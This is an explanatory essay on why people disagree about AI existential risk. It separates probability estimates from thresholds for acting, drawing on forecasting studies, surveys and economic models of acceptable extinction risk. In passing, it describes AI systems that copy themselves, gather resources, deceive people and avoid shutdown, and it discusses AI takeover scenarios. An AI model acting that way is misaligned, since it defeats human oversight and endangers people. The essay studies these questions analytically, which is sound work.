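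He later made the same point on his newer blog, Astral Codex Ten, with the story of someone who takes increasing doses of an untested drug. A friend warns that 100 mg may be dangerous, then 250 mg, then 500 mg, and each dose turns out to be safe. The drug-taker stops listening, takes 1,000 mg and dies. Whether the friend had lost credibility depends on the probability behind the warnings. If the friend had put the danger at 10% each time, there was a 73% chance that all three doses would be safe. At 90% each time, the chance was one in a thousand, and the drug-taker would have had good reason to doubt the friend's judgement. When people warn about AI without giving a probability, others can't tell which of these cases applies to them.

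### Questions that separate the cases

Four questions are usually enough to find out which kind of disagreement two people have:

1. What is your probability?
2. At what probability would you act?
3. What would it cost to act wrongly, and what would it cost to wait wrongly?
4. What evidence would move you?

A probability estimate has to specify an event, a date and an assumption about what people do in the meantime. Hubinger's figure is for the death of all humans within ten years, while the blogger's 2.6% has no real deadline and assumes people would shut down a dangerous system. A threshold has to be set for a particular action, since funding research and banning new models have very different thresholds.

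The third question is a check on the second. Someone who says that waiting wrongly is 1,000 times as bad as acting wrongly, but would act only at a probability of 20% or more, is being inconsistent, because that ratio implies a threshold of 0.1%. They may, like Owen, doubt that the action would work and have left this out of the comparison. They may also be afraid of looking foolish, or may never have thought about the threshold.

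The fourth question can have a fairly exact answer. Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 2% and would act at 10% needs evidence that is about 5.4 times as probable if AI is heading for catastrophe as if it is not. They can say beforehand what would count, such as a particular result in a safety test. Grace recommends writing down such a trigger, so that people at least notice if their standards slip when the time comes to act.

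## What do people who disagree about AI risk disagree about?

Ruth and Owen put the same probability on a catastrophe and disagree about when to act on it. Some real disputes are like theirs, but a few examples cannot show how many. Researchers have asked people on both sides for their probabilities in several ways, and the two sides often give very different numbers. If differences in threshold caused most arguments about AI, those numbers would be similar.

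### Eight weeks of argument

The widest gap comes from an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran it in April and May 2023 with 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). The concerned participants were all experts in the field, suggested by the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by members of the effective altruism movement. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting world events, and the other two were experts.

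The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. For eight weeks the participants read, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

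| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI that outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

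Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the gap. The arguments also had little to do with the small changes in estimates. Six concerned participants lowered theirs, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

A probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, and 0.12% means odds of about 1 to 830, so the concerned group's median odds were about 200 times the sceptics'. The rule for acting compares these odds with a ratio that depends on the payoffs, so a difference in payoffs can matter as much as this difference in belief only if it changes that ratio about 200-fold. Ruth's threshold of 1% and Owen's of 20% differ by a factor of 25 in odds. If Ruth's threshold stayed at 1%, Owen's would have to be 68% to match the gap between the two groups.

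So the two groups could have the same values and still recommend opposite things. Someone who thinks a missed catastrophe is between 4 and 830 times as bad as a needless alarm should act if they accept the concerned group's median estimate, but not if they accept the sceptics'.

Some of the sceptics also had low thresholds. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance. Many sceptics considered their own forecasts worryingly high. These people were not waiting for overwhelming proof, although a 1% threshold is still about eight times the median sceptic's forecast. The remarks are only suggestive, because the participants volunteered them. Rosenberg and colleagues compared forecasts and did not ask at what probability each person would act, or what action they would support.

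The researchers chose the two groups because their probabilities differed, so the project was bound to find a large gap in probability. It therefore cannot show what share of disputes about AI come from such a gap. If the researchers had recruited supporters and opponents of a pause instead, they might have found more people like Owen.

### Why the forecasts stayed apart

Participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would most change either group's estimate. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

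Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate how informative the better questions were with a sceptic who starts at 1%. Such a question has a 20% chance of raising the sceptic's estimate to 3.4% and an 80% chance of lowering it to 0.4%. Raising it to 3.4% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 3.5, while reaching 25%, where the concerned group began, would take a ratio of 33. Small updates do not mean that the participants were stubborn. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that if one question could settle most of a large disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already.

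The groups also wanted different evidence. The sceptics' best questions were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power, while the concerned group's were mostly about alignment research. Sceptics tended to distrust theoretical arguments with many steps but said a real demonstration would shift their views. They thought such arguments were weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio not far above 1. Their probabilities were low, as well as their readiness to sound an alarm, so a strict criterion doesn't fully explain their position, though it looks that way from outside.

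The two groups also started from different priors, because they disagreed about which part of history AI resembles. The sceptics reasoned that the world usually changes slowly, which makes a rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned group reasoned that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for others, as it was for large mammals on most continents.

Readers of the institute's summary disagreed about whether trust in long arguments is a separate cause. One objected that it counts as a difference in worldview only if the concerned group also trusts such arguments on other subjects. Otherwise, they may be defending a conclusion they like. Another replied that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will happen, while a sceptic need only point to the past. The second reader's explanation seems more natural, but the project covered only AI, so its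 results can't be used to test either one.

The forecasts for the next 1,000 years are much closer, at 30% and 40%. That question covered a longer period and more outcomes, including a 50% fall in population and very low human well-being, so we can't tell how much each change contributed to the agreement. But a difference in timing alone can cause a dispute about policy. Someone who expects AI to become the dominant force in 2450 can wait and gather evidence, like a doctor who orders a test before treating. Someone who expects it in 2045 has much less time to do so, even if their values and long-run forecast are the same.

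### Arguments on a podcast

Most arguments about AI happen in public, among people who, unlike the collaboration's 22 members, have not agreed to work together. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) analysed what guests said about AI in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews, from April 2018 to March 2026.

Three language models did the reading. Two worked separately, and a third compared their results with the source and made the final decision. The models listed each speaker's conclusions and the premises behind them, then sorted the premises into five types: present facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and evaluations (claims about what is good or bad). When a speaker left out a premise the argument needed, the models supplied it.

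The models then paired each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one by a different speaker, checked whether they contradicted each other, and found the premises on which the two arguments clashed. Koçak and colleagues call a clash a root if it doesn't depend on the others. If the speakers settled the root, other clashes would disappear. The 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions on existential risk made 9,182 pairs, 82% of which were contradictory.

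| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Expected share |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claim | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Present fact | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Evaluation | 11.1% | 16.6% |

Definitions made up the remaining 4% or so. The expected share is how often each type of premise would be the root of a disagreement if speakers were equally likely to disagree about every premise they used. Evaluations fell 5.4 percentage points below their expected share (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 7.9), so speakers disagreed about values less often than their use of them would predict.

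One pair that Koçak and colleagues compare is Yann LeCun, a prominent AI scientist who thinks the chance of catastrophe is effectively zero, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts it at 99%. LeCun argued that AI will improve gradually and that people will develop countermeasures, such as personal AI assistants that block manipulation as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy compared keeping a superintelligence safe forever to building a perpetual motion machine, and said there is no second chance after an extinction. Koçak and colleagues conclude that the two do not differ in values, because both regard extinction as unacceptable. The root disagreements are about how fast AI will improve, whether its failures will be recoverable, and whether the history of countermeasures applies to irrecoverable failures.

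This is good evidence that LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree about probability, but weak evidence about their thresholds. Ruth and Owen would also agree that extinction is unacceptable, yet their thresholds are 1% and 20%.

Koçak and colleagues expected readers to object that an analysis of what speakers say might miss their values, because speakers seldom state them. Speakers did leave 42.5% of the evaluative premises unstated. The researchers reply that their models put these premises back, and that the adversarial collaboration, whose participants had months to express unstated values, found the same thing. Neither reply fully answers the objection. A model can fill a gap with any premise that makes the argument hold together, such as "human extinction would be terrible", without specifying how many needless pauses would be as bad as one extinction. The participants in the collaboration were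 not asked for that number either, and they were recruited in a way that guaranteed their forecasts would differ.

The method can find disagreements about values when speakers express them. In the debate about AI companions, Eugenia Kuyda said that conversational AI can reduce loneliness. Andrew Huberman accepted the measured benefits but replied that human contact is preferable, and doubted that comfort from an artificial partner was the same kind of good. Evaluations made up 33.4% of all disagreements in this debate, compared with an expected 25.6%. But there were only 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions, so the difference could easily be chance.

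What people disagree about probably also depends on the subject of the conclusion. Sam Altman of OpenAI and the investor Ray Dalio agreed that AI will eliminate jobs, but Altman thought the transition was no cause for concern, while Dalio wanted to treat it as an emergency. Two of their four root disagreements were about values, including whether a change that benefits people on average still calls for urgent action. Most speakers on existential risk were arguing about how great the danger is, which mostly leads to disagreements about causes and forecasts. A debate about whether to pause AI development might produce more disagreements about values, like Altman and Dalio's, although only 6.7% of root disagreements in the employment debate as a whole were about values.

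*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it will arrive.

### Tools or agents

If the two camps exist because people hold different beliefs about how AI works, those beliefs should correlate with views about how fast to build it. Field (2025) tested this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* by emailing 1,090 people who work on AI, 111 of whom answered. About two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers.

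Their answers formed two clusters. People in one cluster see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to think future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can turn them off if they misbehave, and that people overstate catastrophic risks. They also want artificial general intelligence sooner. People in the other cluster see future AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself, and they give safety research a higher priority. The table shows average agreement with some of Field's statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

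| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |

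Field also asked about policy. People who wanted AGI soon rated the statement about turning AI off 3.4 on average, and people who never wanted it rated it 1.8. We would expect this if beliefs about the danger determine policy views, but the causation could also run the other way, because someone eager to build AGI may find it comforting to believe that it could be turned off.

Several statements combine a probability with a threshold, so agreement with them is hard to interpret. "Too far away to be worth worrying about" is partly a forecast and partly a judgement about how soon a danger must be to deserve attention. "Overstated" depends on whose warnings the respondent has in mind. While 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth agreed with both. They may think that the strongest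 warnings are exaggerated but that the danger is still well above the level that justifies some research.

The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with AI safety. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek the same means, such as resources and their own survival. Field suggests that better explanation would help. That would work if people are unconcerned because they don't know the arguments, but less well if they never looked them up because the danger seemed remote. Nine in ten of the people Field emailed did not reply, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge, so the averages for the safety researchers are especially uncertain.

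### Surveys that ask for both

One could test the threshold explanation directly by asking the same people how likely they think AI risks are and which policy they want, then checking whether people who give similar probabilities want different policies. Some surveys have asked both questions. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 120 AI experts and 400 registered US voters. Participants rated the likelihood and impact of 18 risks, from biased decisions to the collapse of civilisation, and said whether AI progress should be paused, slowed, maintained or accelerated.

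Voters wanted slower progress than experts did and rated the risks as both more likely and more damaging. The gap was about twice as large on the impact scale as on the likelihood scale (0.65 against 0.31). This partly supports the threshold explanation, because a greater expected impact makes a miss worse and so lowers p*. But impact ratings are mostly beliefs about what would happen, so voters could have a lower threshold than experts without caring more about the same outcome. Gruetzemacher and colleagues recommend that people who differ about likelihood discuss the causes of a risk, and that people who differ about impact discuss its effects. They report the policy views of each group as a whole, not whether the individuals who saw the most danger also wanted the slowest pace.

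In March 2026, people at a public lecture at Harvard answered a similar pair of questions. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave the lecture, and Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, presented counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the lecture. Beforehand, 57% put the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 40% or more, and 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

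So at least 36% of the audience gave a probability below 40% and still called the risk a priority. Their threshold for calling something a priority was evidently low, as it should be if doing so has little downside. A 2023 survey of AI researchers, which used nearly the same question, found a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Harms's criticism of the 2.6% estimate raised doubt about whether a low figure depends on people reacting. Kestin and Soares removed that doubt by adding an instruction to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, though this may also have increased the estimates.

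The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and so many agreed about the priority that we can't tell which probability separates those who agree from those who disagree. The event showed that arguments can change newcomers' probabilities. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject before gave a higher estimate afterwards, and none gave a lower one. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. But some of the audience may have felt that a higher answer was expected after such a talk.

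The general public is a more mixed sample. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a poll of 2,000 US adults conducted that autumn. Half thought it very likely that advanced AI would do significant harm to humanity if companies developed it without proper safeguards. The pollsters also tested how much people knew about what AI can already do.

| Knowledge of what AI can do | Think significant harm very likely | Want superhuman AI never, or only after confirmation that it is safe |
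|---|---|---|
| High | 67% | 72% |
| Moderate | 52% | 64% |
| Low | 30% | 49% |

The groups that expected more harm wanted more restriction. But at least 19% of the low-knowledge group wanted superhuman AI to be built only with proof of safety, or never, even though they did not think significant harm was very likely. They may have had a lower threshold for wanting restriction, or they may have believed that superhuman AI is more dangerous than the AI in the question about harm. The knowledge test also gave points for knowing that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid shutdown, so it is unsurprising that high scorers worried more.

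Just under two-thirds of the adults supported an immediate pause until developers prove that AI is safe. Taken literally, that answer implies a very low threshold. Someone who would lift the pause only when 99% sure of safety has the same threshold as Ruth, and someone who demands certainty would pause at any risk above zero. Bryson Gillette did not ask how much proof would be enough, and many supporters probably had no number in mind.

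People who are more willing to take risks in general also tend to support AI development more. In *Support for AI Development* (2024), people rated their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10 and how much they agreed that they support further development of AI. Support was on average 0.203 higher for each additional point of willingness. This is the most direct sign in these surveys that thresholds matter, since a person who likes taking risks should need a higher probability of disaster before giving something up. But the result is ambiguous, because people who like taking risks may also expect less harm from AI.

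### Better probabilities, and no threshold

Researchers now elicit probabilities more carefully. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study of 272 experts who spread their probability for each risk across levels of harm over five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Each level had a detailed description, so experts who gave different answers were at least answering the same question.

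*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a May and June 2026 survey of the Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The survey separated the danger of AI from the speed of its progress. It asked how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the chance at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Two experts who agree with both figures could therefore give overall estimates that differ by a factor of up to five, only because one expects faster progress.

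The panel's experts and superforecasters gave similar forecasts for a smaller disaster. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Members of the public gave 35%. If this group and the respondents to the Bryson Gillette poll both represent the American public, many people want to restrict AI while giving a lower probability of serious harm than the experts do, which would suggest a low threshold. But the two surveys had different respondents and described the harm differently, and half of the adults in the poll called harm very likely.

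The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when the US, UK or EU would first restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 50% chance that it would happen by 2030. This is a forecast of what governments will do, and an expert who expects a restriction may oppose it. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* includes both forecasts and respondents' policy preferences. Karger and colleagues found that experts strongly favoured targeted measures such as retraining workers, while the public also supported a job guarantee and a universal basic income. The groups' forecasts also differed, so we can't tell from their preferences alone whether their values differ.

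Survey questions about policy usually measure how strongly people agree. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), for example, respondents rated their support for a ban on AI smarter than humans from 1 to 7. Hana and Piet could both answer 6, even though their estimates of the danger differ by a factor of ten.

To separate people's estimates from their thresholds, a survey would also have to ask how likely a catastrophe must be before respondents would support the ban. A researcher could then compare the two on the odds scale to see which varies more, and check whether people support the ban when their estimate is above their threshold and oppose it when it is below.

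The answers would be less clean than the theory requires, because people who want a ban may raise their estimate of the danger. Many observers in the experiment by Locke and colleagues similarly let rewards affect their confidence. A survey could reduce this bias by asking for the probability before respondents know that a question about a ban is coming.

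## How far do values move the threshold for acting on AI risk?

Economists and philosophers have tried to work out this threshold, which the surveys did not cover. They choose a set of values, treat the probability of catastrophe as known, and calculate p*, the highest probability at which developing advanced AI is still worthwhile. In signal detection terms, the signal is an AI that would kill everyone, and the alarm is a decision to stop. A miss is going ahead with a lethal AI, and a false alarm is giving up a safe one.

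### Growth against extinction

The Stanford economist Charles Jones compares two futures in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). In one, people do without advanced AI and consumption per person keeps growing by 2% a year. In the other, they adopt it, and it either kills everyone at once or speeds up growth, perhaps to 10% a year. Jones also considers a "singularity", in which AI makes consumption infinite immediately.

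The risk worth taking depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value. Economists describe this with a number that Jones writes as γ and others as θ. When θ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, so utility can grow without limit. When θ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and utility approaches a ceiling.

Jones also needs to know how much better it is to be alive than dead. A typical estimate of the value of a year of life in the United States is $250,000, about six times what the average person consumes in a year. With that figure, the highest acceptable risks of extinction are:

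| θ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

The 7.1% can be worked out by hand. If today's consumption is 1 and θ is 2, the utility of a year is 7 − 1/consumption, which is 6 today and 7 with infinite consumption. Jones discounts the future by 2% a year, 1% for impatience and 1% for the chance of dying, so a utility of 7 every year is worth 7/0.02 = 350 in total.

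Without AI, each year is worth 7 minus 1/consumption. The subtracted amount starts at 1 and shrinks by 2% a year as consumption grows. With future years also discounted at 2% a year, the subtracted amounts total 1/0.04 = 25. A constant 7 a year would be worth 7/0.02 = 350, so the future without AI is worth 350 − 25 = 325.

| | AI is safe | AI kills everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | 350 | 0 |
| Stop | 325 | 325 |

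The loss from a false alarm is 25 and the loss from a miss is 325, or 13 times as much. The formula for p* therefore gives 1/(1 + 13), or 7.1%. Infinite wealth is worth so little here because people in rich countries already have most of the utility that consumption can provide.

Longer lives are worth much more. If AI also halved the death rate, the discount rate would fall to 1.5% and a safe AI would be worth 7/0.015 = 467. p* would then be 1 − 325/467, or 30%. Jones explains that the value of longer life does not shrink as people get richer, because it is "in the same units" as extinction risk.

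Another of Jones's models lets the risk build up while the AI runs. Suppose AI raises growth to 10% a year but brings a 1% risk of extinction each year, a figure Jones chose for illustration. The AI is worth running until a year of life is worth 10 times a year's consumption, the ratio of the growth rate to the annual risk. With θ at 1, that takes 40 years, in which consumption grows 55-fold and the total risk reaches one in three. With θ at 2, it takes 4.5 years, and the total risk reaches 4%. If the annual risk were 2%, the ratio would be 5, below today's value of 6, so the AI would not be worth starting at either value of θ.

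People with the same θ can also have different thresholds if their incomes differ. Someone very poor gains much more from growth than someone rich, so Jones expects poor people to be more willing to gamble.

### What a year of life is worth

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask a similar question about an AI that takes over all important decisions. In their model, growth accelerates if the AI's goals match people's, and everyone dies immediately if they don't. The table shows the highest risk a planner acting for humanity would accept, assuming growth of 1.75% a year without the takeover and a discount rate of 3%.

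| θ | AI growth of 5% | AI growth of 30% | AI growth of 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 40% | Anything short of certainty | Anything short of certainty |
| 1 | 8.7% | 45% | 53% |
| 1.5 | 0.11% | 0.28% | 0.30% |
| 2 | 0.0005% | 0.0012% | 0.0012% |

When θ is 1 or below, the planner tolerates a high risk, and this tolerance rises steeply with economic growth. When θ is above 1, the planner accepts almost no risk, however fast the economy grows. Growiec and Prettner consider 1.5 realistic because most studies of individuals find values above 1.

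Growiec and Prettner's results for θ at 2 are thousands of times stricter than Jones's. Both models put a ceiling on utility, but people today are a seventh below it in Jones's model and have almost reached it in Growiec and Prettner's, where growth can therefore add very little. The difference comes from how the models value life. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at the minimum consumption needed to survive, and their results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times that minimum. With θ at 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 times a year's consumption. If annual consumption is $40,000, as Jones assumes, a year of life is worth about $17 million, compared with $250,000 in his model.

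If we keep their growth rates, discount rate and θ of 1.5, but value a year of life at six times a year's consumption, the acceptable risk rises from 0.28% to about 16%. The 0.28% figure is therefore poor evidence of the risk most people would accept for their own sake. It may be closer to the view of someone who thinks humanity's survival matters far more than the lives of the people in it.

Someone who opposes a pause can consistently favour enormous spending on safety research. With θ at 1 and growth of 30%, Growiec and Prettner's planner would accept a 45% risk of extinction if the only alternative were to do without the AI. But the same planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year if the money could remove a 10% risk. At that growth rate, this would put people only about seven years behind.

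### The cost of stopping needlessly

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) makes the fullest case that false alarms do serious harm. About 170,000 people die every day, and a safe superintelligence might prevent most of these deaths. Bostrom thinks AI development is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal heart condition than like Russian roulette.

His simplest model counts only the life expectancy of people now alive, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence permanently gave everyone the health of a 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Launching it now rather than never raises life expectancy if (1 − risk) × 1,400 is more than 40, so any risk below 97% is acceptable. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the current 40, the limit would be 33%.

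The arithmetic is right, but the 97% limit requires valuing 1,400 years exactly 35 times as much as 40 years. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. Discounting at 3% also lowers the limit in his model from 97% to 44%.

Bostrom then asks how long to wait if safety research is reducing the risk. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, the best delay without discounting is eight months when the risk starts at 20% and nine years when it starts at 50%. His later models recommend reaching the necessary capability quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before deployment, because researchers can learn the most by testing the actual system.

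The eight-month figure depends on a simplification that overstates how many people would die during a short delay. Bostrom represents 40 years of remaining life as a constant 1 in 40 chance of dying each year. For a population of 8.2 billion, that means about 200 million deaths a year, but the actual number is about 62 million, or 170,000 a day. The death rate among people alive today will rise as they grow old. If 0.9% of them die each year over the next decade, Bostrom's formula gives a delay of nearly ten years instead of eight months.

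Lost growth is another cost of pausing AI. If AI could raise growth from 2% to 10% a year, people at the end of a ten-year pause would have less than half the consumption they could have had.

Bostrom also lists ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. Pausing too early might make people unwilling to pause later. If people ignore the warnings and no catastrophe follows, those who gave them may lose credibility. Work might move to military programmes or to less careful countries, and a temporary pause might become permanent. Lost credibility raises p* by making a false alarm worse, while work moving elsewhere raises it by making a hit less valuable, because the pause fails to prevent the danger.

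### Later generations and the option of waiting

Economic models usually give less weight to benefits and harms that come later. With θ at 1.5, a 3% discount rate and 30% growth, Growiec and Prettner's planner would build an AI that was certain to kill everyone, provided it did so at least 196 years after taking over. With a discount rate of 0.2%, extinction would have to be about 3,600 years away. Without any discounting, the planner would never build such an AI, because an endless future is worth more than any finite one.

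Caring more about later generations can lower or raise the threshold. When Jones reduces the discount rate by about 1.5 percentage points, with θ still at 2, the acceptable risk of extinction for infinite consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. But if AI also halves the death rate, the same reduction raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because all later generations would live longer too. In a simplified example from Jones, the same number of people are born each year and AI doubles their lifespan, so someone who adds up the years of good life should accept a 50% risk of extinction.

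Bostrom leaves future generations out of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. In a note introducing the online version, he says that other important factors would matter for deciding which timing is best overall. Someone who gives future people equal weight might accept a delay of centuries if it made extinction much less likely.

The results for later generations change again if people can wait. Jones's cutoffs compare adopting AI now with never adopting it, but people could also adopt it after a pause, whereas extinction is permanent. In the example worked by hand, a ten-year pause followed by infinite consumption loses only the first ten years' shortfall. That loss is (1 − e^(−0.4))/0.04, or about 8, compared with 25 for stopping forever. If research in those ten years removed the danger completely, the pause would be worthwhile at any risk above 2.4%, compared with 7.1% for stopping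 forever. If research only halved the danger, the threshold would be 4%. If AI would also halve the death rate, a pause that removed the danger would be worthwhile above 6.3%, compared with 30% for stopping forever.

These lower thresholds hold only if research works and the pause ends. Houlden's 2024 extension of Jones's model also considers pauses. In August 2025 Houlden corrected an error in the code and found that pausing is the best choice under some of the assumptions.

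### Limits borrowed from reactors and aircraft

Other industries state how much risk they accept. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) gives two examples. In US aviation, failures that would prevent a safe landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the UK nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death from a plant is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

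Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, applies this approach to extinction. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), he starts from an acceptable nuclear meltdown risk of one in ten million a year and argues that the acceptable risk of extinction must then be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. In testimony reported by PC Gamer, he also gave one in 100 million as a yearly limit. A 10% chance of extinction within a decade is about 1% a year, a million times that limit.

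Russell's limit is only 10 to 100 times stricter than the one for a meltdown, although extinction would kill far more people than 100 meltdowns. If only the number of deaths mattered, his limit should be much stricter. But a limit for reactors also depends on what society loses by closing one, and people can usually get electricity elsewhere. Bostrom thinks 170,000 people die each day for lack of superintelligence. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that industries calculate their thresholds in different ways and that no single approach fits all of them.

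Suppose a safe superintelligence would prevent every death, so that delaying it by a year would lose 62 million lives. For someone who counts only the 8.2 billion people now alive, a year's delay is worthwhile if it avoids a risk of extinction above about 0.75%. Russell's limit of one in 100 million would be justified only if extinction were as bad as losing about 6 quadrillion lives, around 750,000 times the present population. Someone who counts all the people who might ever live could easily accept that figure.

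The threshold also depends on facts. If superintelligence would take decades to produce cures, or if ordinary research would find most of them anyway, a delay would cause far fewer deaths. If a year's delay caused 100,000 deaths, the threshold would be about 1 in 82,000, even for someone who counted only people now alive. Russell and Bostrom could therefore disagree because they value future people differently or because they make different predictions about medicine.

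People also differ on whether a risk to everyone at once is equivalent to a separate risk to each person. Jones's planner treats a 10% chance of extinction as equal to the certain death of 10% of the population, though Jones notes that many people disagree. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) traces a similar distinction to the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr, between individual risk (one person's chance of dying in a year) and societal risk (the chance of an event that kills many people). Growiec and Prettner note that when only some people die, the children of others carry on, which is a reason to be stricter about extinction. A person might reasonably accept a 5% risk of dying in surgery and still refuse a 5% risk of human extinction.

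### Risks that other people choose

In Bostrom's surgery analogy, the patient decides whether to have the operation, but with AI a few companies are deciding for everyone. Coxon's resignation post, which accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives, drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Olle Häggström, a 58-year-old mathematician, made a similar complaint in his reply to Bostrom. He wrote that the head of Anthropic has more influence than almost anyone on whether Häggström will live to 65, and called the case for speeding up AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

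Growiec and Prettner also expect a small group of political leaders or company heads to decide, and think these people are unusually willing to risk extinction. Even if most people's values implied a threshold below 1%, the decision might follow a much higher one. But Russell told Fortune (2026) that he believes each of the company heads would like to stop, but that competitors would overtake any company that stopped alone and investors would replace its chief executive.

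Lack of consent can be counted as a harm of going ahead, even if nothing goes wrong. In the example worked by hand, suppose imposing the gamble is as bad as taking one year of life, at today's standard, from everyone. That harm counts as 6, which lowers p* from 25/350 to 19/350, or 5.4%. If it were as bad as taking a little over four years, p* would be zero, and no risk of extinction would be acceptable.

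Others think consent is a condition that benefits cannot outweigh, just as a surgeon may not operate on an unwilling patient, however good the odds. On that view, no calculation of p* can justify going ahead without consent. NDTV reported that Russell had urged governments to set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence, which would at least move the decision from companies to public authorities.

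A ban would also impose risks on people who had not agreed to them. A dying person who would accept a 50% chance of extinction for a cure could not make that choice if governments stopped the research. Bostrom's models imply that old, sick and poor people should generally want superintelligence sooner than young, healthy and comfortable people should. Whatever date governments or companies choose, some people will face a risk they would have refused.

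## Where have AI developers set their alarm lines?

AI companies make smaller decisions of this kind whenever they release a model. Economists can treat the probability of danger as known, but a company has to estimate it from test results. The signal is a model that could, for example, help an amateur make a biological weapon. The alarm is a set of extra safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers and stronger protection against theft of the model.

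### Two defaults

Tests often leave it unclear whether a model is dangerous, so a company needs a default. It can add safeguards only if the tests show danger, or add them unless the tests rule danger out. The second default is the more lenient criterion, and the two can lead to opposite decisions from the same results.

Suppose half of new models are dangerous, and the tests separate dangerous models from safe ones with a d′ of 2. One company adds safeguards only when it is 90% sure that a model is dangerous, while another adds them unless it is 90% sure that the model is safe.

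| | Once danger is shown | Unless danger is ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| p* | 90% | 10% |
| c | 1.10 | −1.10 |
| Dangerous models that get safeguards | 46% | 98% |
| Safe models that get safeguards | 2% | 54% |

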